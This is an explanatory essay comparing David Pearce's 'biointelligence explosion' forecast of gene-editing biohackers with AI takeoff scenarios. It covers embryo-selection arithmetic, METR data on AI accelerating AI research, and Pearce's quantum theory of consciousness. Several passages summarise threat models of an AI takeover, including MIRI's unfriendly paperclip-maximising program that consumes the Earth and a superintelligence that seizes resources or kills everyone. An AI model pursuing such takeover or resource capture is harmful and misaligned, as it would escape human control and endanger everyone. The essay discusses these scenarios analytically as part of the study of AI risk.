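# David Pearce's "The Biointelligence Explosion" as an alternative to AI takeoff

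## What the essay argues and where it came from

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) is a book chapter by David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Pearce argues that the first minds to far surpass today's humans will be our descendants, who will get there by rewriting their genes with the help of AI. He thinks they will feel more as well as reason better, care about every creature that can suffer, and use biotechnology to end suffering.

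The more familiar forecast is that software will overtake people by improving itself. Futurists use the term "AI takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Pearce offers his biointelligence explosion as an alternative. He takes much of his vocabulary from computing. He calls humans and other animals "organic robots", their genes "source code", and people who edit their own genes "biohackers".

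### The forecasts Pearce argues against

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The same reasoning holds for any designer that can improve on its own design, whatever it is made of, and Pearce applies it to people instead of machines.

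Two groups had taken Good's idea in other directions. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing power and expects humans to merge with their machines. As Pearce summarises this forecast in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), brain implants join human minds to AI, researchers reverse-engineer the brain around the middle of this century, and people then begin to "upload" themselves by scanning their brains and running the result on a computer. The forecast ends with the line between biological and nonbiological minds disappearing.

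The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected something more abrupt. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from Good's paragraph and asks how quickly a mind improves if it reinvests its gains in improving itself. Software can copy, edit and debug itself far faster than a species can evolve, so a single program might become far more intelligent than humans in months, days or even minutes. According to Pearce, MIRI worries that such a program would most likely be unfriendly. Even without hating anyone, it might use up the Earth in pursuing a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

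Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines, while Yudkowsky describes machines replacing humans. In 2012 Pearce argued that both scenarios, though very different, assume that engineers can build a superintelligence without first understanding consciousness. One version of this assumption is that consciousness has no bearing on thinking. The other is that a good enough copy of a brain will be conscious, whether or not anyone understands how. Pearce rejects both versions, and much of the chapter explains why.

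### The volume it appeared in

The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a 20-chapter collection that Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited for the academic publisher Springer. The book uses "singularity" to mean a point at which technology changes human life so fast and so deeply that it breaks with the past. The editors sent contributors fifteen questions. One was what it would mean for technological evolution to replace biological evolution, and how far our posthuman descendants would differ from us.

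After an overview, Part I of the book argues that a singularity of artificial superintelligence is likely, Part II covers its dangers, Part III covers posthuman superintelligence, and Part IV presents sceptics' views. Pearce's chapter opens Part III, which also includes Randal Koene's case for copying human brains into machines, Dennis Bray's warning that a working copy may need much more than a model of neurons and synapses, and David Roden's worry that posthumans may drop humanity's moral heritage altogether. Most chapters have a short invited reply. The reply to Pearce is by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who doubts that anyone could simulate a self-edit well enough to trust it.

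Pearce also co-wrote the overview, in which Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2013) distinguish a scenario where software minds improve themselves at a runaway pace from one where enhancement technologies turn humans into something beyond human. They call the second scenario a "biointelligence explosion" and assign all of Part III to it, including Koene's discussion of uploaded brains. Pearce uses the phrase more narrowly in his own chapter, where it means a runaway rise in intelligence among biological minds. He argues there that nobody will ever upload a conscious mind to a digital computer.

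The overview also says that a hypothesis counts as one about a singularity if it involves both acceleration and discontinuity. Pearce claims both for gene editing, though he is wary of the word "singularity". He writes that people who talk portentously about "The Singularity" risk being "not even wrong" by presenting their own ignorance of the future as an event. He asks whether a "Biosingularity" is any better defined than the technological kind, but doesn't really answer.

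### Abolitionism

Pearce argued for ending suffering long before he wrote about superintelligence. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto he publishes through his own network of websites, BLTC Research, outlines a strategy for ending suffering in all sentient life. He calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". It is usually called abolitionism, or the abolitionist project, and it aims to use biotechnology to end involuntary suffering in humans and other animals.

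Pearce bases his proposal on an evolutionary account of suffering, in which pain and low mood exist because they helped our ancestors' genes spread. In the 2012 chapter he adds that genes could have coded for lifelong happiness just as easily, but animals that felt discontent, jealousy and anxiety left more descendants. He thinks improving people's circumstances does little to change this, because each person has a hedonic set-point, a level of well-being they tend to return to after good or bad events. On his reading of the evidence, people today are on average no happier than their Palaeolithic ancestors, despite the technology developed since.

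So Pearce proposes to raise the set-point itself genetically. Feelings would still rise and fall with events, but even the lowest point would be pleasant. He doesn't want uniform bliss because he thinks a creature that felt the same whatever happened could not act intelligently, since it would have no signal to tell better from worse. People could keep their existing tastes, such as preferring Mozart to Morrissey. He argues that his proposal is compatible with most ethical systems, from Kant's to Buddhism, provided they aren't committed to preserving involuntary suffering.

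That sounds outlandish, but Pearce's defenders point to the history of anaesthesia. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* (2006) describes how doctors once objected to its use in childbirth. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics, thought labour pains a "desirable, salutary" expression of the life force, and an American medical journal of 1847 recorded the belief that surgery needed pain to work. Pearce suggests that the belief in indispensable emotional pain may one day look as quaint. The comparison shows that people can mistake a familiar pain for a necessary one, but not that low mood is as dispensable as surgical pain, which an anaesthetist removes for a few hours rather than for life.

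Pearce's ethics is a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering comes before increasing happiness. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes his position as "lexical", meaning that happiness counts only when choosing between options that involve equal suffering.

A negative utilitarian like Pearce has no obvious reason to care whether the next dominant minds are biological. An AI that feels nothing does not suffer, and if it wiped out everything that does, suffering would stop. Pearce acknowledges that under some value systems, a universe containing only paperclips would be a good outcome. He also lists people who share his ethics among the dangers because, as he wrote in 2012, idealists are more likely than misanthropes to destroy humanity. A compassionate negative utilitarian who knew how to make bioweapons might decide to use them to end suffering.

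Pearce also hopes for minds that enjoy states better than anything humans now know. He thinks suffering across the living world will be dealt with well only if somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. He cares which kind of mind comes next because, he says, a machine that feels nothing could turn all the matter within its reach into bliss or misery without any insight into the difference.

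### The argument in five steps

Pearce's chapter covers subjects from bats to psychedelic drugs to quantum physics, and he never lists the steps of his argument. In order, they are as follows.

1. **People will edit their own genes with AI tools.** Biohackers will begin with individual genes, move on to clusters, and eventually change hundreds of genes at once. Few of them will need to read raw DNA, because "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, will do the modelling and give them simple controls.

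2. **The gains will feed on themselves.** People who have made themselves more intelligent will build better editing tools and use them to become more intelligent again. Pearce concedes that germline editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm and which children inherit, would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to do this. He rests the explosion on somatic editing, which changes the body of a living person.

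3. **Digital computers lack sentience and so lack part of intelligence.** Pearce calls them "zombies", systems that behave intelligently but feel nothing. By his account, computers had made no progress towards sentience between 1946 and 2012. His ideal, "full-spectrum superintelligence", has to master what minds feel as well as what they compute, and of the six criteria he gives for it, he finds only one that faster computers clearly help to meet.

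4. **Full understanding of other minds brings benevolence.** A mind that fully represented your pain would feel it as its own, and would act to relieve it much as you pull your hand out of a fire.

5. **The outcome is life without suffering.** Minds with this understanding, and with control over their own biology and that of other species, will phase out the genetic basis of suffering throughout the living world.

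The first two steps are forecasts about biology, and they could come true while the rest failed. If computers can match or beat us at everything without having feelings, gene editing might work just as Pearce hopes and still leave enhanced humans less capable than machines. If understanding doesn't bring kindness, enhanced people could be as cruel as anyone else and able to do more harm.

Part of the conclusion does not depend on anyone becoming a superintelligence. Pearce expects parents who can choose among embryos to prefer happy temperaments, which would raise the average hedonic set-point from one generation to the next. This would help humans but not wild animals, whom the abolitionist project also covers.

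### What Pearce expects of AI

Pearce expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement", and his biohackers need powerful AI from the start, so he isn't predicting that AI will stall. They feed in genetic data, run many simulations, adjust the edit and simulate again. Better AI makes this process faster. He suggests that later this century they may run these simulations on quantum supercomputers.

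Pearce also accepts most of the advantages that the Singularity Institute saw in software: it runs far faster than biology changes, it copies without limit, and programmers can easily edit and test it. He expects people to carry "narrow-spectrum" digital superintelligence on chips in their bodies and brains, giving them ready access to formal knowledge. Kurzweil also foresees implants, but he sees the biological brain as a stage on the way to something more durable. Pearce's posthumans keep an organic core because, in his view, only the organic part feels anything.

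An AI that proves theorems or writes software better than any person would be consistent with Pearce's forecast, because he already expected machines to do that kind of thinking. He is much more doubtful that they will come to understand people or cope with open-ended surroundings, but says it is probably safest to be agnostic.

Pearce therefore writes that the greatest threat to sentient life is unaltered human nature rather than a rogue program. He points out that men killed over 100 million other humans in the twentieth century, and that the world was spending well over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. He expects future wars to combine nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with narrow AI. His ranking of the risks leaves out timing. Pearce himself thinks political compromise over enhancement could take centuries, and a dangerous AI could be built before then.

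### How the text changed

Springer gives 2012 as the copyright year of *Singularity Hypotheses* but issued the e-book and hardback in April 2013, so references to the chapter use either year. Pearce kept revising the online version until 2016. He replaced the Singularity Institute's name with MIRI's and added a passage on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, which the printed chapter doesn't mention. The passage calls CRISPR-Cas9 a "gamechanger" and says the genome-editing revolution is accelerating. The update was light, and a few paragraphs later the online text still has the old sentence saying that even crude gene editing takes laborious techniques.

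Pearce returned to the subject in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, his chapter in Steven Gouveia's collection *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and last updated its online preprint in 2026. The chapter expands his earlier contrast between biological and nonbiological successors into three possible futures. "Fusion" is Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, "replacement" is the outcome MIRI fears, and "co-evolution" is Pearce's own forecast, in which people and AI keep improving each other while people remain biological. He admits that co-evolution is likely to sound tame compared with the other two.

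## Can people edit themselves into ever greater intelligence?

In Pearce's scenario, biohackers use narrow AI to simulate a genetic change, make the change in their own bodies, and use their increased ability to design the next one. For this to become an explosion, each round has to make the next one faster or more productive. If every round added the same small amount, people would get smarter at a steady pace. If the easy gains came first, progress would level off.

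Pearce relies on genes because the effects of drugs such as stimulants wear off. Someone who changes a gene keeps the change and can build on it.

### Changing children and changing adults

The length of a round depends on whose genes people change. On the germline route, parents pick or alter an embryo, and the child has to grow up and train before contributing to the next round. Pearce expects embryo screening to come first, then gene therapy and genetic enhancement, and eventually embryos with designed genomes. He calls the result "a momentous discontinuity" but says it would not be a Biosingularity, because the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to build up.

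Somatic editing would change the genes of people who are already adults, so there would be no need to wait for an edited child to grow up. Pearce expects it "later this century". Besides swapping genes, biohackers would use stem cells to grow new neurons, and might reshape their skulls to hold a larger brain, since an adult's head no longer has to fit through a birth canal. They would use software to adjust every gene in every region of the brain, along with the chemical switches that turn genes up and down.

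In 2012, Pearce could point to little existing technology. He mentioned nanochannel electroporation, which uses an electric pulse to drive genetic material into cells through very fine channels. He expected machines that could inject up to 100,000 cells at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so such a machine would need about 860,000 batches to treat them all, even if it could reach them inside the skull.

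Somatic editing has since advanced considerably. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare disease that stops the liver from clearing ammonia. They used a gene-editing drug that they had designed for him alone in about six months. This is the kind of made-to-order edit Pearce imagined, but it corrected a single faulty gene in an organ that takes up such drugs readily. Editing for intelligence would be harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most large molecules out of the brain.

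In the 2023 essay *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith and a co-author proposed sending gene editors into the brain to change large numbers of genetic variants. Even if delivery worked, it's unclear how much an adult would gain, because some of those variants probably have their effect while the brain is forming.

### The NR2B example

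Pearce works through one example of a self-edit, which involves the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of this gene, adjusted to become more active as the mice aged. These "Doogie mice" learned better than ordinary mice, but they were also more sensitive to pain.

So a biohacker who wants the extra gene has to plan a second edit. Pearce suggests inserting a "low pain" variant of SCN9A, a gene that regulates pain sensitivity, into the nerve cells that detect injury. How much the edit reduces pain matters, because some SCN9A mutations abolish it altogether, and people who can't feel pain often fail to notice burns and broken bones.

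Pearce says the factors to consider "soon snowball" as people make more edits. Two edits form only one pair, but a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these combinations might have an effect that no single edit has. He replies that biohackers will have powerful software to help.

The mouse experiment is also weaker evidence for self-editing than it seems, because Tsien's team added the gene before birth and didn't test adding it to a developed brain.

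### Trials, regulation and accidents

Pearce doubts that anyone will test such edits properly. Humans live so long that a randomised trial would take decades, and he thinks well-controlled trials may be impossible because only identical twins share a genome. He also expects ethics committees to reject most proposals. Biohackers would go ahead anyway, much as technically skilled people install open-source software instead of letting a corporation control their computers.

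Pearce expects governments to try to stop people from editing themselves, perhaps with a genetic version of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, but leaves open how far they would succeed. He also thinks some states might run their own enhancement programmes. He says there will "most probably" be some accidents and personal tragedies at first. In defence, he argues that every act of sexual reproduction is already an unpoliced genetic experiment, though he admits that this argument can also count against his position.

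The argument about unique genomes would also rule out ordinary drug trials, which average over people with different genes. Skipping trials would also disrupt the cycle of self-editing, because a biohacker has to know whether the last edit worked before building on it. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay on genetic prediction, puts the average difference between one person's IQ scores 30 days apart at 8 points. Someone could not tell from such a test whether an edit had added two points.

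### Nourbakhsh's reply

Nourbakhsh, the roboticist who wrote the invited reply, takes Pearce's software metaphor seriously and asks how anyone would test the code. As a system becomes more complex, its possible states multiply until no set of tests can cover them. His example is the Toyota Prius, which is far simpler than a human being. Its engineers were responsible for making sure the brakes never failed, but they missed a rare combination of vibration, braking design, sensors and firmware.

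Biohackers would need tools that don't exist, such as a debugger that could isolate part of the brain without making the person unconscious, and a way to return to the last stable version of themselves. Nourbakhsh expects companies selling these tools to have enormous power over their customers. He imagines one offering a discount to people who let it give them a habit of praising a particular root beer at parties.

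Nourbakhsh gives an example from his own field, robotics. Some roboticists in the 1980s tried to reach human-level intelligence in layers. They got simple behaviours working, fixed them in place and added more complex ones on top. But the second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project, which lost its funding. Nourbakhsh thinks biohackers would likewise end up spending all their time undoing the unintended consequences of earlier edits. Pearce's own example shows this pattern, since the only purpose of the SCN9A edit is to repair damage from the NR2B edit.

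To catch such problems in advance, a biohacker would have to simulate a complete person in a simulated world and see what happens when "Me" becomes "Me-2.0". Nourbakhsh calls such a machine the "Everything Engine". Any simulator less faithful than reality would miss some side effects, and he says steady growth in computing speed won't produce a perfect one. He thinks superintelligent AI needs the same engine, because it would have to reason through the consequences of every possible action. On this view, Pearce's forecast depends on a computing breakthrough just as large as the one the AI singularity requires.

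The AI half of this argument looks much weaker now. Developers have built very capable systems without an Everything Engine, by training them on huge amounts of data and testing what they can do. That makes Pearce's position harder to defend, because a biohacker can't discard a brain that fails its tests the way developers can discard a model.

Biohackers wouldn't need the engine for every edit. Millions of healthy people carry the common variants linked to intelligence, so copying one of those is much safer than inventing a new one. The objection is strongest for genomes outside the range that anyone has been born with, and the genome of a biological superintelligence would be well outside it.

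### If AI sets the pace

Pearce writes that "the smarter our AI, the greater our opportunities for reciprocal improvement". But AI speeds up only part of the loop. Better software might cut the simulation from years to minutes, but neurons would still need time to grow and rewire, and people would need time to learn to use their altered brains. Once simulation is quick, this growth and learning takes up nearly all the time in each round, so further progress in AI hardly speeds up human improvement, while the AI itself keeps getting better.

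An AI that could predict how hundreds of edits would change a human mind might also be better than its users at designing AI, and it could test those designs without waiting for anyone's brain to change. Its users would still get cleverer, but the AI would now be designing their upgrades, so they wouldn't be bootstrapping themselves in Pearce's sense.

Part of Pearce's answer is that people will live in symbiosis with AI and carry it in their bodies, so they will share its gains. This helps if they remain in control of it. But it doesn't make the organic brain any faster, and if an implanted chip does most of a person's thinking, AI has still overtaken the brain.

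Pearce also argues that digital computers lack sentience and so can never be fully intelligent. If he is right, there are things AI will never understand, but it might still design better technology than people can, or take control of resources people need.

Pearce doesn't answer the question of timing. He says it's possible to outline fast and slow take-offs for organic robots but doesn't outline any. The quantum supercomputers he hopes for would again speed up only the simulation, and they offer large speed-ups only for certain kinds of problem.

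### How much embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is already on sale, so it is possible to put numbers on the germline route. A couple going through IVF has several embryos, and a company gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking one at random is:

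**expected gain in IQ points = E(n) × √R² × 15 ÷ √2**

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score explains, and its square root is the correlation between the two. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings having only half the genetic variance of the whole population.

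*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports the best published R², 16.4% for a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database. With an R² of 16%, the gain from choosing among ten embryos is about 6.5 IQ points.

That calculation assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers. Most studies compare unrelated people, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains. Among strangers, a score can reflect family advantages, such as having educated parents, as well as a child's own genes. Embryos from one couple share those advantages, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, the evidence of this problem is strongest for cognitive and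 educational traits.

The developers of the new score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings, and its correlation with the reasoning test fell only from 0.406 to 0.355. Because a short test measures intelligence imprecisely, they also used these siblings and a second group to estimate the score's link with underlying ability, which came to 0.448. They sell a product based on the score and haven't released its weights, so outsiders can't recompute these figures. However, they report a similar pattern for a score built from public data.

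*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is less optimistic. It puts the accuracy of earlier scores between siblings at 4.9%, with a ceiling of 14% for any score of this type, and its simulations give at most about 6 points from ten embryos. The formula gives nearly the same answer:

| Assumption about the score | Correlation | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---:|---:|
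| Earlier score, R² of 4.9% | 0.22 | 3.6 points |
| New score, as measured between siblings | 0.355 | 5.8 points |
| Sceptical essay's ceiling, R² of 14% | 0.37 | 6.1 points |
| New score, assuming no drop between siblings | 0.40 | 6.5 points |
| New score, corrected for imprecise tests | 0.448 | 7.3 points |

The gain grows more slowly than the number of embryos or the accuracy of the score. Doubling the embryos from ten to twenty would raise it from 6.5 points to 7.9, and the sceptical essay calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic. If cleverer geneticists tripled the score's accuracy, so that it explained half of all variation, the gain from ten embryos would less than double, to about 11.5 points.

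A generation takes about 25 years, so if everyone used embryo selection and each round added another 6.5 points, the average IQ would rise by about 26 points in a century. The average person would then be about as able as the top 4% are now, which would transform a society but fall far short of superintelligence. Pearce himself considers the germline route slow. Selecting for intelligence also wouldn't do much for his other goal, greater happiness, since the new score's developers found no clear link between the score and happiness among siblings.

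Marketing can make the gain sound larger. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, offers embryo predictions that include intelligence, CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). It charges about $6,000 and advertises a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. That figure compares the best embryo with the worst, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup* (Komando, 2026). The article adds that one outside analysis puts the best embryo's advantage over an average one closer to 5 points.

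The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that doctors should not use these tests to select nonmedical traits. Nucleus sells them anyway, which somewhat supports Pearce's doubts about how far anyone can control genetic enhancement.

Embryo editing could go further than embryo selection, which can only choose among combinations of the parents' genes. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to work on embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing inherited disease. D'Agostino (2026) argues in *Optimized Offspring* that embryo editing tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. But each edited child would need a couple of decades to grow up.

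### How fast AI is moving

The research group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

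Forecasters often describe the growth of AI time horizons by a doubling time, which isn't comparable to the twenty-five years that one round of embryo selection takes. A doubling time describes how quickly one measure of AI performance grows, and nobody can convert hours of software work into IQ points. Human researchers and bigger computers also contribute to each doubling, so a doubling isn't a round of self-improvement.

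A more useful question is when each process begins to speed itself up. An embryo that parents select in December 2026 might become a working scientist around 2050, whereas AI is already helping to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

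Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if each doubling took a year, AI would close it in about five years. Naam says the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer, but the gap would have to grow enormously to give embryo selection time to catch up.

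Pearce's biointelligence explosion depends on somatic editing, which can't yet be included in the comparison. Nobody has completed a round of somatic editing to increase intelligence, so how long one would take is unknown.

### Enhancement as a defence against AI

Yudkowsky, whose forecast Pearce was arguing against, also wants people to become more intelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. They suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might then be able to work out how to build it safely.

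Yudkowsky and Soares's plan doesn't need an intelligence explosion. A modest number of people somewhat more able than today's best researchers might be enough, and a lasting halt to AI development would give them time to grow up and do the work. Pearce's loop needs AI to keep improving, because AI runs its simulations. He wants enhancement mainly to change what minds can feel and understand, and he considers unaltered human nature a greater danger than rogue software. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement because they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like today's methods.

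## Why Pearce thinks digital computers cannot be fully intelligent

AI is improving far faster than people can edit themselves, so Pearce's forecast holds only if there is something AI will never do. He argues that digital computers will never feel anything, and that a system without feelings can't fully understand minds or cope with the world as animals do.

Pearce could be right that digital computers cannot feel and still be wrong about what they can do. A calculator presumably feels nothing, yet it is better at arithmetic than any human.

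### The six criteria

Pearce calls intelligence a "folk concept" and thinks IQ tests measure only a narrow part of it. He says a full-spectrum superintelligence needs at least six things, though he calls the list provisional:

1. A unified simulation of the world. The mind has to combine colours, edges and movements into whole objects in a single scene, and keep the scene up to date.
2. A self. Without one, Pearce says, there is nobody to be intelligent, only a collection of algorithms.
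3. Mind-reading, which means working out what others think. This includes nested cases such as "he believes that she hopes that they fear that he wants".
4. A sense of what matters. Pearce contrasts people who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture.
5. Command of many kinds of consciousness, including dreams, psychedelic states and senses that humans lack.
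6. Rule-following, mathematical and linguistic intelligence, the kind that IQ tests measure.

Pearce says faster computers clearly help with the sixth, but he calls the picture "murkier" for the others. AI's mathematical results of 2026 are therefore consistent with his view.

Some of Pearce's other criteria require feeling by definition. He defines the unified simulation as one that somebody experiences, so a computer that feels nothing cannot meet that criterion. It might still do what the simulation is for, such as crossing a road safely.

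Pearce labels the sixth kind of intelligence "autistic", and writes that autistic people can't read other minds or even their own. He takes this from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's "mindblindness" theory of the 1990s, which has held up poorly as a general account of autism. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, found that several of the classic results had failed to replicate. Autistic groups do score lower on average on many mind-reading tests, but their scores overlap heavily with everyone else's. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, had adults pass information along a chain, and the chains of autistic people did as well as those of non-autistic people. Most autistic people aren't mathematical prodigies either, but Pearce's argument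 about computers doesn't depend on the label.

### The binding problem

Pearce argues that unified experience performs functions animals need to survive, and that classical (non-quantum) computers can't produce it. He concludes that such computers can't model the world, or other minds, the way animals do.

When you watch a red ball roll past, some of your neurons respond to its colour, others to its edges and others to its motion. These neurons are in different parts of the brain, and their results don't come together in any one place. The binding problem is to explain how you still see a single red ball rolling.

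To show that binding is useful, Pearce points to people in whom it partly fails. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion. In an interview with Vinding (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, Pearce gave the example of someone facing a pride of hungry lions. If that person's brain couldn't bind, it would still process a great deal of information, as brains do in dreamless sleep, but the person would probably get eaten.

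These disorders are weaker evidence than they look. Akinetopsia comes from damage to a brain area that computes how things are moving, so the patient loses that computation as well as the experience of motion. Either loss could explain why she can't judge when to cross the road.

Pearce also argues that experience must affect behaviour, because otherwise we could never talk about it. This is a good reason to think that experience affects what humans do, but it doesn't show that a machine would need experience to do the same things.

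Pearce's case against computers starts with the unusual suggestion that matter consists of experience. Physics leaves this possibility open because it describes how matter behaves, not what it is in itself. If he is right, each neuron might have a tiny amount of feeling. But these separate feelings wouldn't add up to a mind, just as 1.3 billion Chinese people don't become one giant person by talking to each other.

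In the interview with Vinding, Pearce applies this to software. He argues that even if every 1 and 0 in a computer were a "pixel" of experience, the program would run as before, and the pixels would stay separate however fast or complicated the program became. He says the same of artificial neural networks, so his argument covers today's AI as well as the older rule-based software he often had in mind in 2012.

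But a brain also looks like a lot of separate cells sending each other signals, so by the same reasoning we should be zombies too. Pearce agrees, and concludes that the brain must be doing something that classical physics can't describe.

### The quantum conjecture

In quantum physics, several particles can share one state that can't be split into a separate state for each. Physicists call the state coherent while its components keep a fixed relation to one another. Pearce conjectures that the neurons that process colour, edges and motion briefly enter such a state, and that your experience of the ball is that state.

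Quantum coherence is easily destroyed in a warm, wet environment like the brain. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that heat would destroy any large-scale coherence there within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is probably not a quantum computer.

Pearce accepts the estimate but rejects the conclusion. He thinks each unified brain state lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds, like one frame of a film, so the brain runs through about ten trillion of them a second. He doesn't claim that we notice events that brief. In his account, signals from the eyes arrive much more slowly and select which states the brain produces. He puts the delay between an event and our experience of it at about 150 milliseconds.

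This reply implies that the frames contribute very little to the brain's computation. Even light travels only 0.03 millimetres in 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain areas that handle colour and motion are centimetres apart. No information could pass between them within a frame, so ordinary nerve signals would already have had to match the colour to the motion. The shared state might explain why the result feels unified, but that wouldn't make it a source of the extra computing power that Pearce's argument also requires.

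He admits that his view is far from mainstream, and told Vinding that it was "only a conjecture, not an affirmation of belief".

### How to test it

Pearce proposes no test in the printed chapter. He calls the idea "experimentally testable" in the subtitle of *Does physicalism entail monistic idealism?* (2014). Qualia Computing's *Schrödinger's Neurons* (2016) includes the abstract of a conference talk in which he described an experiment, and he gives the details in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*.

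Researchers would grow a network of neurons in a dish, train it to recognise various inputs, and record which neurons fire together for each input. They would then use interferometry, which detects quantum states by their interference patterns, to look for shared states lasting less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

Pearce predicts that the neurons in the shared state will be exactly the ones that fire together. He is wrong if the network recognises a chair but the interference comes from the neurons for a hippopotamus. He is also wrong if there is no interference, which would mean that quantum mechanics breaks down in large systems.

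Nobody can run this test yet. *Probing quantum mechanics with nanoparticle matter-wave interferometry* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo et al., 2026) reports interference with clumps of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, while a single neuron has very roughly 100 trillion atoms. Physicists also send their particles through gratings in a vacuum, where living neurons would die. Even a clean match might not settle much. Neurons that fire together differ physically from their neighbours anyway, and the match wouldn't show that the shared state was an experience.

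The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed a rival quantum theory, which locates consciousness in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* by giving rats a drug that binds to microtubules. The rats took about 69 seconds longer to pass out under anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia, but that role might not involve quantum physics.

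*At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* (Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues, 2022) uses results from an underground laboratory in Italy to argue that the simplest version of the Penrose–Hameroff theory is highly implausible. In that version, quantum states collapse in a particular way. Pearce's theory doesn't involve collapse, so neither result is much evidence for or against it.

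### What would a computer be unable to do?

The blogger Peter McCluskey, reviewing *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2013, couldn't tell how a lack of conscious experience was supposed to limit an AI. He wondered whether the AI would be bad at predicting people or wouldn't care about its own goals.

Pearce mostly argues that a digital computer would be bad at predicting people. He says that a computer that couldn't understand minds from the inside would have to calculate what every atom in a person's brain will do, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He allows that simple patterns in behavior also help. For example, you can predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today without understanding his mind.

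But a system can model people in far more detail than noticing that Fred catches the bus, without tracking atoms. A language model learns from billions of sentences in which people explain what they want, fear and believe. It can pick up detailed patterns in how people think, and it doesn't obviously need to feel anything to do so.

Pearce accepts that a zombie could fill the world with bliss or misery, so it could pursue a goal effectively without caring about it.

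A computer without experience would still face a narrower limit, because it could never know what experience is like. Pearce illustrates this with a species of super-intelligent bats that have language, science and opposable thumbs. We could build a sonar device and turn its signals into pictures or sounds, but that would only give us more human sight and hearing. He says we'd need neurons like the bats' to know what their world is like. Bats are an easy case, because they are fellow mammals and evolution has already put their sonar experience to use.

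Pearce also imagines a tribe of brilliant rationalists who have all been blind from birth. One takes a drug that makes him see colours and insists that this is hugely important. The others think he has gone mad. We know he is right, but he can't prove it to them, and no amount of reasoning will show them what he means.

The tribe is missing something, but it could still work out the laws of optics and build cameras, telescopes and weapons. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, lectured on Newton's optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. If computers are like the tribe, they can't study one subject at first hand, but they may still beat us at nearly everything else.

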